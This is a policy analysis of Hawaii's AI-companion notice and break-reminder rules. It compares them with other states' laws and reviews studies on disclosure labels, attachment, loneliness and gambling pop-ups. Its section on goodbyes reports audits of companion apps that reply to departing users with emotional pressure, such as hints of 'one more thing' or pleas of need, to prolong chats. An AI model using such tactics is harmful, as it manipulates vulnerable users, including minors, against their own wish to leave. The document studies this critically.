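The best evidence on closeness comes from Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*. They recruited 492 students aged 18 to 35 through German universities for two studies. Participants spent about 15 minutes exchanging written answers to set questions with a partner who seemed to be live, but the researchers had prepared the partner's answers in advance, using either real students or an AI model playing fictional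 students.

The second study tested the effect of the label on 334 participants, who discussed personal topics such as their most treasured memory. About half believed that their partner was human and half that it was AI, regardless of which had written the answers. They then rated how close they felt to the partner by choosing one of nine pictures of overlapping circles. The average rating was 3.72 for partners labeled as AI and 4.17 for those labeled as human, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation (partial eta squared of 0.015).

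Kleinert and colleagues found that people still felt closer to their partner after an exchange when they believed it was AI. Closeness rose by about one point, compared with 1.2 points for partners labeled as human. Participants wrote less to a supposed AI, about 182 words compared with 198, but there was no significant difference in how much they disclosed about themselves.

In the first study, all participants believed that their partner was human. Those who discussed personal topics felt closer to their partner when AI had written the answers than when real students had (4.48 against 3.85). Someone who mistakes a companion chatbot for a human may therefore form a stronger bond with it than with a human stranger, which is a reason to correct the mistake.

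Other experiments have found similarly small effects on how people judge a message. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, participants rated advice labeled as human 0.27 standard deviations more empathic and 0.28 standard deviations more reliable than advice labeled as AI. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, every participant received AI-written replies with randomly assigned labels, and they rated the replies labeled as human more empathetic.

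Labeling a reply as AI-generated does not necessarily remove the comfort it gives. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an earlier study in which people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI. But when the labels were accurate, they felt equally heard by AI and by humans, because the AI's replies were supportive enough to offset the effect of the label.

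Disclosure seems to do even less against persuasion. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, a chatbot argued for one of 60 policies in a conversation of two to six turns. One group saw no disclosure. A second group saw a card for at least ten seconds saying their partner was an AI chatbot and not a person, then a banner above and below the chat throughout. For a third group, the card and banner also said that the chatbot had been instructed to change their opinion, and the card quoted those instructions.

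| Disclosure | Average shift toward the chatbot's position, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| That the partner is AI | 13.1 points |
| That the partner is AI and is trying to persuade | 6.3 points |

For the second group, the researchers did more than fail to find an effect. They had decided in advance that a difference under 3.7 points would be too small to matter, and the data ruled out anything larger. The AI label also made no meaningful difference to how warmly people felt toward the chatbot or how manipulative they thought it was. People had noticed the label, since 97.8% correctly remembered it afterward.

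These results are consistent if a notice works mainly by changing what people believe. Kleinert and colleagues compared people who thought their partner was AI with people who thought it was human. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr compared people who had seen a label with people who had not, and nearly everyone in both groups already knew the chatbot was AI. The disclosure that worked told people what the chatbot was trying to do, which they had not known.

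An equivalent notice for a companion chatbot might say that the company designed the chatbot to keep the user chatting. Act 248 does not require such a notice, and an experiment on policy arguments cannot show whether one would help a lonely teenager, but the notice would at least tell many users something they do not know.

### Attachment in people who already know

People can become attached to a chatbot while fully aware that it is software. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), an analysis of users' own discussions, found that users attached emotional significance to conversations they knew were artificial. Some described the AI as a substitute for human contact. These accounts do not show how often people become attached despite this awareness.

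Experimental evidence supports the same conclusion. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), a relationship-seeking AI model increased every measure of users' attachment, including reliance on the AI and the feeling that it understood them. The questions used to measure attachment openly referred to "the AI". Attachment was strongest when the model was moderately rather than intensely relationship-seeking.

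A companion chatbot's style may matter more than a label saying it is AI. Adolescents in *I am here for you* (2025) felt closer to a chatbot with a "relational" style than to one with a "transparent" style (3.62 against 2.83) and trusted it more (3.95 against 3.64). Style explained about 25% of the variation in closeness. That figure is not directly comparable with the 1.5% for the label in the German study, because the designs and age groups differed and this study did not test a notice. But the gap is large enough to suggest that the effect of a warm, personal style could easily outweigh that of a label.

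People can also see humanlike qualities in a chatbot without believing that it is human. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to chat with a companion chatbot or play word games for ten minutes a day over 21 days. On average, the chatbot had no significant effect on their social health or relationships. People with a stronger desire for social connection tended to see it as more humanlike, and those who saw it as more humanlike reported that it had more effect on their dealings with family and friends. A notice could correct the belief that a chatbot is human without changing how humanlike it seems or how much the user wants social connection.

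Mick Tobin of the Young People's Alliance told Hawaii's legislators that "AI survivors" consistently say disclosures help them understand logically that a chatbot is not sentient, but they still feel intuitively that it is an emotional partner (in the 18 March packet that opens with testimony from the Hawaii State Department of Education, 2026). This testimony is consistent with the experiments but is weaker evidence, because Tobin did not say how many people had reported this or how the Alliance had chosen them. It also concerns people who felt harmed, a group unlikely to include anyone whom a disclosure had protected.

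### The argument that reminders may do harm

Linnea Laestadius of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee and Celeste Campos-Castillo of Michigan State University argue in an opinion paper, published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* on 18 February 2026, that repeated reminders may fail and may even hurt the people they are meant to protect. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarizes the paper, and Campos-Castillo explains it further in Higley's *Ask the expert* (2026). Their argument mixes findings with predictions.

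| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| People in relationships with chatbots know that they are not human | Data from several studies |
| Knowing this does not prevent strong attachment | Data from several studies |
| Reminders will therefore do little to reduce attachment | Inference |
| People confide in chatbots partly because they are not human, and confiding deepens attachment | Data on each half separately |
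| Reminders may therefore increase confiding and attachment | Inference |
| Some users are sad that their companion is not human | Data |
| Reminders may therefore distress isolated users | Inference |
| Some vulnerable users may want to leave this reality to join the chatbot | Conjecture from individual cases |

The first inference is the strongest. If someone already knows a chatbot is AI and is attached to it anyway, there is little reason to expect that reminding them will end the attachment. The AI label result in the persuasion experiment supports this, although the experiment measured warmth after a single conversation, not attachment.

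The prediction about confiding is less convincing. Some teenagers do value a listener that is not a person. In Common Sense Media's 2025 survey, as reported by Education Week (2025), 14% said they relied on companions because "they don't judge me", and 12% felt comfortable telling them things they would not tell a friend or family member. But a user who knows that the companion is AI already has this reason to confide, so it is unclear what a reminder would add. In the German experiment, people who believed that their partner was AI wrote less and disclosed no more. In the first study, their own disclosure was also not significantly related to closeness.

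That experiment cannot establish whether reminders help vulnerable users, because Kleinert and colleagues excluded people with mental health problems and studied a first meeting between strangers rather than an established relationship.

The prediction of distress is more plausible, because some users already feel comforted by a companion but sad that it is artificial, which researchers call a "bittersweet paradox." Interrupting a conversation to remind them could easily make the sadness worse. Hawaii's Office of Wellness and Resilience told legislators about an American Psychological Association warning that some young people may rely on these tools as their only private or psychologically safe outlet (in the packet that opens with Hayashi). A badly timed reminder would hurt these users most.

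The last step has the least support. Campos-Castillo cited a young person who died by suicide and whose final message expressed a wish to join the chatbot. Campos-Castillo also mentioned two teenagers who had written a phrase from an online community interested in moving to alternate realities. But Campos-Castillo told Higley that outside stress and mental health struggles may have driven both that interest and the chatbot use. Neither example shows that a reminder contributed to a death. The possibility is serious enough to influence how a company words and times its notices, but it is not evidence that notices in general are dangerous.

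The two researchers accept that reminders may be useful in some contexts and may be less harmful in less emotional conversations, and they want research on when to send and when to pause them. Their criticism applies more to some laws than others. New York's law, for example, requires companion chatbots to tell users that the AI "is unable to feel human emotion", which a lonely person may find harsher than being told only that the AI is not human.

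### The State Council's argument from distress

Hawaii's State Council on Mental Health includes mental health providers, people who use mental health services, and families. The Council saw disclosure as more useful for people in distress, reasoning that the distinction between machine and person may fade for a young person as distress deepens. In the packet that opens with Hayashi, it added that judgment may change too.

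The Council cited no study for this point and attributed it to discussion among its members, prompted by reports from other states of chatbots responding unsafely to suicidal young people. The members' experience gives the argument some weight, but it rests on clinical judgment rather than measurement.

The argument could also mean either that a person in distress loses track of the fact that the companion is a machine, in which case a notice might help, or that the person still knows but no longer cares, in which case repeating the fact will not help. The Council explained that the young person may be "simply seeking a response", which fits the second meaning better. Read that way, the Council described the problem much as Laestadius and Campos-Castillo do, but drew the opposite conclusion about notices.

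The Council and Campos-Castillo disagree less about what should happen in a crisis. The Council wanted chatbots to avoid harmful responses and direct users to appropriate support, and it did not present disclosure as enough by itself. Campos-Castillo wanted policymakers to draw on best practice for handling mental health crises. When a child writes about wanting to die, a notice that directs them to a person who can help is easier to defend than one that only says the companion is not a person.

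### One notice, a permanent label or repeated notices

A single notice before the first message can correct the false belief that a chatbot is human, provided the person reads and believes it. Participants in the German experiment similarly learned from the consent form what kind of partner to expect. But people may skip the notice, or the companion may later claim to be human. Someone who joins the conversation partway through, such as a sibling borrowing the phone, will not have seen it.

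A permanent label solves those problems because it is on the screen whenever doubt arises and does not interrupt a painful conversation. The banner in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment is the closest test of the label that Hawaii allows for known minors. People noticed the banner, but it barely changed how they responded to the chatbot. This is discouraging for anyone who expects a label to create emotional distance, but it is not a reason to avoid using one to prevent mistakes.

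Repeated notices are the only one of these forms that reminds users during a long conversation that the chatbot is AI. Their main weakness is habituation, the tendency to respond less to something the more often it recurs. If an operator uses timed notices, a teenager who chats for a little over two hours every evening would see an opening notice and two hourly messages a day, or about 90 a month. The teenager would probably pay less attention to the ninetieth than to the first.

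Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledged that even their more effective disclosure might weaken as users got used to it. Their participants had only one conversation each, so the high rate at which they remembered the label is weak evidence of how people would respond to a label they see every day. Users may likewise stop noticing a permanent label, though it wouldn't irritate them by interrupting.

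Habituation matters more if reminders are meant to weaken a user's attachment to a companion than if they are meant to correct a belief that it is human. Ignoring later notices does little harm once users know that the companion is AI, but if each notice is supposed to weaken the attachment a little, users have to keep paying attention to them.

An hourly reminder may also arrive at a bad time, such as while a user is describing a bereavement. Laestadius wants to know when reminders should pause, but an operator that has chosen timed notices under Hawaii's Act cannot skip one for a known minor. It can send the notice early, at a calmer moment, because the Act sets only a minimum frequency. Operators can avoid the timing problem by using the permanent label instead.

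A companion could also make clear that it is AI through the way it talks. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which concerns teenagers' overreliance on companions, recommends replies that are warm but honest about not being human. It also advises against companions that express jealousy, neediness or distress when users leave. This design proposal is untested, but it addresses the companion's manner, which seems to influence how close users feel to it more than a label does.

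### What researchers have not tested on minors

None of the experiments described here tested notices on minors while they used a companion chatbot. The studies of labels involved adults, mostly in a single short exchange, and the study of adolescents compared conversational styles. Campos-Castillo told Higley in February 2026 that there was no clear evidence that reminders stop people from forming attachments.

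To fill this gap, researchers would need to follow the same young people for weeks, since a notice might work at first and then lose its effect, or upset only those who have become attached to the companion. They would need to record whether participants believe the companion is human, how close they feel to it, how much they confide in it and how they feel just after a notice appears. They would also have to report results separately for groups such as confused 12-year-olds and isolated 16-year-olds, because an average could hide a notice helping one group and hurting the other.

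Hawaii's law allows some of this research. An operator may not withhold notices from known minors to create a comparison group, but it could randomly assign users to either the permanent label or the timed notices and compare the results, with suitable consent and protections for users in distress. The timed notices also tell minors to take a break, so researchers would have to vary the wording of the hourly message to separate the effect of the AI disclosure from that of the interruption.

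## Whether reminders to take a break reduce use

A break reminder protects users only if long conversations harm them and the reminder shortens those conversations. Experiments suggest that regular chatbot use can make adults somewhat lonelier, but they have not isolated the effect of long conversations. Nobody appears to have published a test of break reminders in a chatbot. On gambling sites and social media, prompts that users can dismiss have usually done little to reduce use, while forced breaks of 15 minutes have done more.

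### Heavy use, loneliness and dependence

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in which 981 adults used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voice modes, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. After adjusting for time spent, voice users were slightly less lonely and slightly less dependent on the chatbot than text users, though this advantage faded with heavier use. People given personal topics were slightly lonelier but slightly less dependent than those who could discuss anything. Participants who chose to spend more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after adjusting for how they started.

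Because participants chose how long to chat, the trial cannot show that the extra time caused these outcomes; lonely people may chat for longer. OpenAI said that the correlations for extended daily use were not causal. Participants averaged just over five minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged no more than 28, so the trial provides little evidence about hour-long conversations.

It is also hard to establish cause from longer observational studies. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries. Loneliness seemed to lead people to chatbots, which may then have made them lonelier. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed Character.AI users for about a year and found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because users had less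 contact with people. But only 439 of the 1,182 participants completed the second survey.

Session length is closer to what Hawaii's reminder addresses. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), a study of active users of companion chatbots, found no significant direct relationship between session length and loneliness. The two were linked only through problematic use, meaning compulsive use that harms other parts of a person's life. On that evidence, an hour of chatting by itself is a poor warning sign compared with difficulty stopping.

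Two experiments in 2026 provide better evidence of cause. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked a group of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. The first group became lonelier and less satisfied with life, reported more depressive feelings and ate more dinners alone. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the experiment had 12,365 participants and that those who chatted with AI found the conversations pleasant. Users may therefore not notice that anything is wrong.

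In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested removing access to AI rather than reminding people to take breaks. They paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and used a browser extension to block 36 services. Loneliness fell by a tenth of a standard deviation more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, and the two-week group also reported seeing more people in person. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after the experiment ended.

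Neither experiment varied the length of a conversation, and giving up AI for two weeks is a much bigger change than pausing because a message suggests it. Zhao and colleagues found that people who normally spent more time with AI each day benefited no more than the others, which is a reason to doubt that using AI for a few minutes less each day would make users less lonely. But most of their participants used ChatGPT for practical tasks, so the result may not hold for companion chatbots.

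A companion's design can also affect dependence. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* found that 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, and treated this as a sign of dependence. The study estimated that one additional person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one. When the conversations were also emotional and personal, the estimate was one in 11. These users might welcome a break reminder but be less able than others to act on it.

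The simplest argument for teenagers taking breaks is that chatting takes up time. A child who chats until two in the morning loses sleep even if the conversation itself is harmless. Neuroscience News' *Teens Struggle to Break Up with Their AI Chatbots* describes a Drexel University study in which teenagers said that dependence on AI had made them lose sleep, lowered their grades and strained their relationships. These are the teenagers' own accounts, and they do not show how common such problems are.

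### Whether safeguards weaken in long conversations

Long conversations may also be riskier because a chatbot's safeguards can weaken as a conversation continues. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards were sometimes less reliable in long conversations because parts of the model's safety training could degrade.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that MIT researchers found a later OpenAI model significantly better than earlier ones in simulated mental health crises, although it still responded poorly to users who felt addicted to chatbots. That result does not establish whether the model's safeguards hold up after several hours of use.

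Safeguards weakened by a long conversation stay weakened if the user dismisses the reminder and keeps typing, so a reminder helps only if the user stops. An operator could do more by starting a new conversation after the break, so that the model no longer works from hours of earlier messages.

### Break reminders in chatbots

ChatGPT has had break reminders since August 2025, when OpenAI announced "gentle reminders during long sessions". Safety researchers who worked on the company's trial with MIT had suggested the idea months earlier. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the researchers were unsure how hard to press the product team, and some colleagues considered the study too small and poorly designed. The company adopted the idea only after reports of severe effects on some users.

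OpenAI's sample message read, "is this a good time for a break?", and users had to choose "Keep chatting" to continue, according to Entrepreneur's *Is Your ChatGPT Session Going On Too Long?*. The company did not announce how often the message would appear. OpenAI could have compared users who see the reminder with users who do not, but it does not appear to have published any results.

Academic work has not established whether break reminders reduce use. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), a study of how users come to rely on companions over time, recommends that companions suggest breaks and remind users of the people in their lives, but the study did not test this. The nearest evidence comes from companies' measurements of what people do after a prompt in their products.

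### Prompts that users can dismiss

TikTok introduced a 60-minute daily limit for minors in March 2023. Users who reach the limit see a prompt that they can easily bypass. In a company experiment, the limit reduced teenagers' average use from 108.5 to 107 minutes a day, or 1.4%, according to the Associated Press article *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*. The figures come from internal documents that Kentucky quoted in a lawsuit against the company.

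The same documents suggest that TikTok did not want the prompt to work much better. Kentucky alleged that the company judged the prompt's success partly by whether media coverage improved public trust, and planned to "revisit the design" if teenagers' use fell by more than 10%. TikTok replied that the complaint took outdated documents out of context. If Kentucky is right, the experiment shows only that a deliberately weak prompt achieves little, and a company that wanted teenagers to leave might design a more effective one.

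TikTok also showed users videos that encouraged them to stop scrolling. *States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) reports that an executive internally described these videos as useful talking points with policymakers but "not altogether effective". Another internal document stated that minors, unlike young adults, lack the executive function to control their screen time. This is a serious problem for Hawaii's reminder, which is meant for minors and leaves them to decide whether to take a break.

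Studies of online gambling have measured, in larger samples, what people do when a message appears. Auer and Griffiths (2015), in *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up*, analyzed 1.6 million sessions on a gambling site that showed a message after 1,000 consecutive slot games, or about an hour of play. The original message told players how many games they had played and asked whether they wanted to continue. Of the 11,232 sessions in which it appeared, 75 (0.67%) ended immediately.

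The site then adopted a fuller message, which told players that few people play so many games, that the chance of winning does not rise with time, and that a break often helps. Only about 1.4% of sessions ended when it appeared. The new wording seems to have doubled the effect, although the researchers compared two periods rather than randomly assigning players. The study counted only immediate exits, so it would have missed someone who left ten minutes later.

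The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Do Behaviorally Informed Pop-up Messages Curb Problematic Gambling Behavior?* (2023) reports two large field experiments in which no message significantly reduced players' spending. On average, published studies suggest that gambling pop-ups are more effective than this, at least in the short term, but results vary widely.

One of the strongest results involved limits that people set for themselves. *A Critical Review of the Harm-Minimisation Tools Available for Electronic Gambling* describes an experiment in which 59 students chose how much money they were willing to spend and then played a simulated slot machine. About 90% of those who saw a reminder of their limit kept to it, compared with 43% of those who did not. The experiment was small and the limit concerned money rather than time, but the result makes sense, because a reminder of the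 user's own decision gives a better reason to stop than one whose timing was chosen by legislators. An operator could try this by letting teenagers choose a finishing time and mentioning it in the reminder.

### Breaks that stop the session

A forced break takes effect whether or not the user agrees to it. Norway's national gambling operator, Norsk Tipping, already stopped online players for 90 seconds after an hour of continuous gambling when researchers tested longer breaks. Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues (2023), in *Cooling Off and the Effects of Mandatory Breaks in Online Gambling*, studied 23,234 players randomly assigned to breaks of 90 seconds, five minutes or 15 minutes. Players given longer breaks tended to stay away longer after the break ended, and they clicked the logout button more often.

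An earlier analysis of the experiment, *The Effect of Mandatory Play Breaks on Subsequent Gambling Behavior*, found that 15-minute mandatory breaks led to disproportionately longer voluntary pauses than five-minute or 90-second breaks. Players did not bet more when they returned. But little of the effect lasted after the operator went back to 90-second breaks, and what remained was mainly among players who had received many of the longer breaks.

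Short breaks may do little to reduce use. *The Effect of a Mandatory Play Break on Subsequent Gambling Behavior* describes an earlier study of 7,190 Norwegians using gambling terminals. A forced 90-second break after an hour of play did not shorten their next session, and they spent more over the following 24 hours than similar players who had not been stopped. However, the players in the comparison group had all quit before the hour was up, so they may have been less intense gamblers to begin with.

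Online games may be a closer comparison to AI companions than gambling is, because players do not bet money on every move. China has restricted minors' playing time by law since 2019, but children can get around the limit by using an adult's account. Minors could get around a forced break on a companion app in the same way.

Hawaii requires only a message, so its reminder falls in the weaker group. An operator could add a 15-minute pause, but the gambling studies cannot show whether that would be safe on a companion app. A 15-minute lockout does little harm to a gambler, but it could cut off a teenager who is describing thoughts of suicide. A forced pause would need an exception for a crisis, or at least a way to reach human help.

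### Replies that pressure users to stay

A reminder can prompt someone to leave and still fail if the companion then talks them out of it. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found that users said goodbye in 12% to 23% of conversations across three chatbot datasets, and in more than half of the longest ones. The users most likely to see an hourly reminder, those in long conversations, are therefore also the most likely to say goodbye and give the companion a chance to respond.

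The researchers tested how six popular companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, an AI model playing the user exchanged four messages with the companion and then said goodbye. On five of the apps, an average of 37% of replies to the goodbye used emotional pressure. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced no such replies, so a companion can work without them. The apps may have changed since this 2025 audit.

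De Freitas and colleagues then ran an experiment with 1,161 adults to measure whether the pressure worked. Each participant chatted with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. They could then leave at once or continue for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Average time before leaving | Average further messages |
|---|---|---|
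| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Hint that there is "one more thing" to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Role-played grab of the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Complaint about not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Protest that it is too soon to leave | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Plea that Jessie needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

The hint kept people writing by making them curious, while the more forceful replies made some people angry enough to argue. Others stayed to be polite. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed, and in a sample of those who kept writing, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

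If a break reminder at 22:00 prompts a teenager to type "ok, going to bed", the companion can restart the conversation by replying that it has one more thing to say. In the experiment, that hint kept people 82 seconds longer than a neutral farewell did, almost as much time as TikTok's prompt cut from a teenager's daily use. The delay could be longer with a companion the user has known for months, since these participants had only just met Jessie.

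Operators have both commercial and legal reasons to avoid such replies. In a further experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to quit the app and criticize it to others. Hawaii's separate rule against discouraging known minors from leaving would cover most of the replies in the table.

Some companions prolong conversations more gently. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users reported that their companions ended each turn with a question. One companion wished a student well at school and asked to hear all about it that night. Constant questions leave no natural stopping point, so a reminder will usually arrive while the user still has a question to answer. An operator that wants its reminder to work could have the companion drop the follow-up question just before it appears.

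### One hour or three

A one-hour interval has more research support than a three-hour one, mainly because researchers have studied it. Auer and Griffiths reviewed three studies on the timing of gambling messages. In one, a message after 60 minutes reduced playing time more than messages after 15, 30 or 45 minutes. Another found no difference in how many people stopped after messages at 30 and 60 minutes. The third linked a 60-minute message to slightly shorter sessions. Auer and Griffiths concluded that an hour was probably the best time for people who play excessively, but none of the studies tested a longer interval. Google's argument for three hours in Hawaii was not based on evidence about users.

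Reminders at the shorter interval also reach many more people. In a survey of 404 regular users of AI companions, more than 90% said their sessions lasted less than an hour, according to MIT Media Lab's *Supportive? Addictive? Abusive?*. An hourly reminder would therefore appear in the usual session of fewer than one in ten users.

The survey has no figure for three hours, but the table gives a rough range. It starts from the highest number consistent with the survey, 100 in every 1,000 users, and uses two assumptions about how quickly people leave after the first hour.

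| Assumption | Users whose usual session reaches one hour | Users whose usual session reaches three hours |
|---|---|---|
| Nine in ten leave during each further hour | 100 | 1 |
| Half leave during each further hour | 100 | 25 |

On these assumptions, an hourly reminder reaches at least four times as many users as a three-hour one, and possibly 100 times as many. The survey covered only usual sessions, and most users probably have a long one now and then, so either reminder would occasionally reach more people than these estimates include. Teenagers may also chat for longer than the people surveyed.

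If chatbot users responded like the gamblers who saw the fuller message, about 1.4 of the 100 who reached an hour would stop immediately. With a three-hour interval, well under one in every 1,000 users would stop. Chatbot users might respond better than gamblers, who often want to win back their losses, but no published data show that they do.

The reminder is meant for the minority who chat for a long time, so the small numbers alone are not an argument against it. A bigger weakness is that Hawaii's law counts only continuous interaction, whereas TikTok's prompt depended on total use over the day. A teenager who talks with an AI companion for 40 minutes before school, 40 at lunch and 40 in bed may spend two hours with it every day and never see a break reminder.

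## Designing one product for Hawaii and other states

Most AI companions are available in every state, so an operator rarely designs its notices for Hawaii alone. Tobey and colleagues counted twelve states with companion chatbot laws at the start of September 2026. The laws in Hawaii, New York and California were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. California and New York have since changed what they require for minors.

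One set of notices can satisfy all the notice rules compared here, assuming federal law does not override them. The set must include a repeated notice for adults, which Hawaii does not require. Notices will not be enough for minors in New York and California, where new laws restrict the AI companion itself.

### How the rules compare

| State | AI notice for all users | AI notice for minors | Break reminder for minors | Is a permanent label an alternative? | In force |
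|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii | If a reasonable person would take the companion for a human | Label, or start of each session and hourly | Hourly, unless the operator uses the label | Yes | 14 July 2026 |
| New York | Start (at most once a day) and every three hours | Same as for adults | None | No | 5 November 2025 |
| California, current rule | If a reasonable person would be misled | Yes, repeated every three hours | Every three hours | No | 1 January 2026 |
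| California, new rule | No change | Repeated "periodically" | "Usage reminders", with no set interval | No | 1 July 2027 |
| Washington | Start and every three hours | Start and hourly | None | No | 1 January 2027 |
| Oregon | If a reasonable person would take the companion for a human | Yes, repeated every three hours | Every three hours | No | 1 January 2027 |

New York's notice is the simplest. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025), the operator must tell every user, in speech or writing, that they are not communicating with a human. The section does not require the operator to say that the AI cannot feel emotion, although that requirement is sometimes attributed to New York's law. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) gives the start date as 5 November 2025. Google cited New York when it asked Hawaii for a three-hour interval, but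 New York's notice doesn't mention a break.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) is closer to Hawaii's law. It requires a general notice under nearly the same condition and a message to known minors with nearly the same content. California's interval between messages is three times as long, but an operator there cannot avoid the message by displaying a label. A known minor who chats for more than six hours must get at least two break reminders in California but may get none in Hawaii. California requires the message "by default", which suggests that someone may be able to switch it off.

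Washington requires more AI notices but no break reminders. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires a notice to every user at the start of an interaction and every three hours, even if nobody could mistake the chatbot for a human. The interval falls to an hour if the operator knows that the user is a minor or if the chatbot is "directed to minors". A permanent on-screen label may not be enough, because the law does not list a label as an option and requires a notification at set times, which suggests a separate message. An operator could still argue that a permanent label provides notice at least every hour.

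*Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) sets out Oregon's three-part definition, which Hawaii's follows almost word for word. California and Washington instead base their definitions on whether a system can sustain a relationship, which could cover tutors and general assistants. An operator that shows notices only on products covered in Hawaii could therefore miss some that California and Washington cover.

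Georgia and Colorado have very different rules. The Georgia General Assembly chose the same intervals as Washington, with an hourly notice if the operator knows or reasonably should have known that the user is a minor. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) gives a start date of 1 July 2027. In Colorado, from 1 January 2027, an operator must tell minors "persistently, repetitively, or responsively" that they are interacting with AI, according to a fiscal note from the Colorado General Assembly. The bill as introduced explained those three options as a permanent label, a notice at the start and every three hours, or an answer when the minor asks. If the final law works the same way, a Colorado operator could comply by having the chatbot answer truthfully when a minor asks whether it is AI.

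### California's new law and a possible gap

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), the law replaces the current notices to known minors with a longer set of duties for operators that admit children. An operator must give a child usage reminders and a notice that they are interacting with AI, in child-appropriate language, and must reinforce that notice periodically during long interactions.

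It must also limit a child to one hour per continuous session and a total of two hours a day across all the operator's companion chatbots. Only a parent can change these limits, and they stay in place if no parent has linked an account. A teenager who chats for 40 minutes three times a day never triggers Hawaii's reminder but reaches California's daily limit.

California's new duties begin on 1 July 2027. The provision repealing the old ones has no start date of its own, and most California laws take effect on the 1 January after they are signed. California may therefore have no special notice for minors in the first half of 2027. GovBuddy's *SB 300* shows another bill that would amend the same section and keep the three-hour reminder, so an operator should check which version governs before relying on this gap. Continuing the reminder through June is simpler, and Oregon will require one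 anyway.

### The strictest common rule

Taking the most demanding part of each state's notice rule produces four requirements:

1. Every user gets an AI notice at the start of each session and at least every three hours.
2. A minor gets an AI notice at least every hour.
3. A minor gets a reminder to take a break at least every three hours, or every hour in Hawaii if the operator does not use the label.
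4. The operator applies the minors' rules to anyone it has reason to believe is under 18, and to every user of a product directed at minors.

A national design with an opening notice, a permanent label and an hourly break reminder for minors would satisfy the minors' column of the table, apart from California's new limits on time and features. Adults would see only the opening notice and the label, but New York and Washington require a further notice for them by the third hour of a chat. The operator could argue that the label is enough, but adding one message every three hours is easier than defending that argument.

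With that addition, the design suggests breaks more often than any of these states requires. Once the label is on the screen, Hawaii no longer requires a break reminder, and California and Oregon require one only every three hours. Washington's hourly message has to mention AI but not a break. An operator could include the break suggestion in only every third hourly message and still comply in all of these states. But this would have little benefit, because the hourly message appears anyway and one more sentence does not add an interruption. Suggesting a break every hour also gives the operator a second way to comply in Hawaii if someone disputes whether the label is persistent or visible.

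The same wording can work in every state. For a companion called Mia, the hourly message might read: "You are talking with AI, not a human. Mia and this chat are artificially generated. It's time to take a break." The first sentence covers New York's notice and Hawaii's general notice. The second includes the phrase "artificially generated", which appears in the California, Washington, Oregon and Hawaii rules. A nine-year-old may not understand that phrase, so a product for younger children needs something plainer, such as "A computer program makes up everything Mia says". The notice for adults can leave out the break reminder.

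California also requires the app or website to disclose that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors, which an operator could easily miss. Adam's Law leaves this rule in place.

### Where notices are not enough

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's second law on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) prohibits a list of "unsafe AI companion features" unless the operator has used an approved age-assurance method to determine that the user is not a minor. A user of unknown age therefore gets a version without those features.

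New York prohibits a product from asking children "unprompted or unsolicited emotion-based questions" that go beyond a direct response. A product meets Hawaii's definition of an AI companion only if it asks such questions. New York also prohibits outputs that imply a personal relationship with the user, and the use of personal matters the user mentioned in an earlier session. A product that meets Hawaii's definition therefore cannot lawfully offer those features to a child in New York, even if it displays notices.

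An operator can keep minors out, as Character.AI has done with open-ended chat, or build a version for them without the prohibited features. If it offered that version to minors everywhere, it would have a good argument that the version is not an AI companion under Hawaii's law. It should still keep the notices, because California and Washington define companions more broadly.

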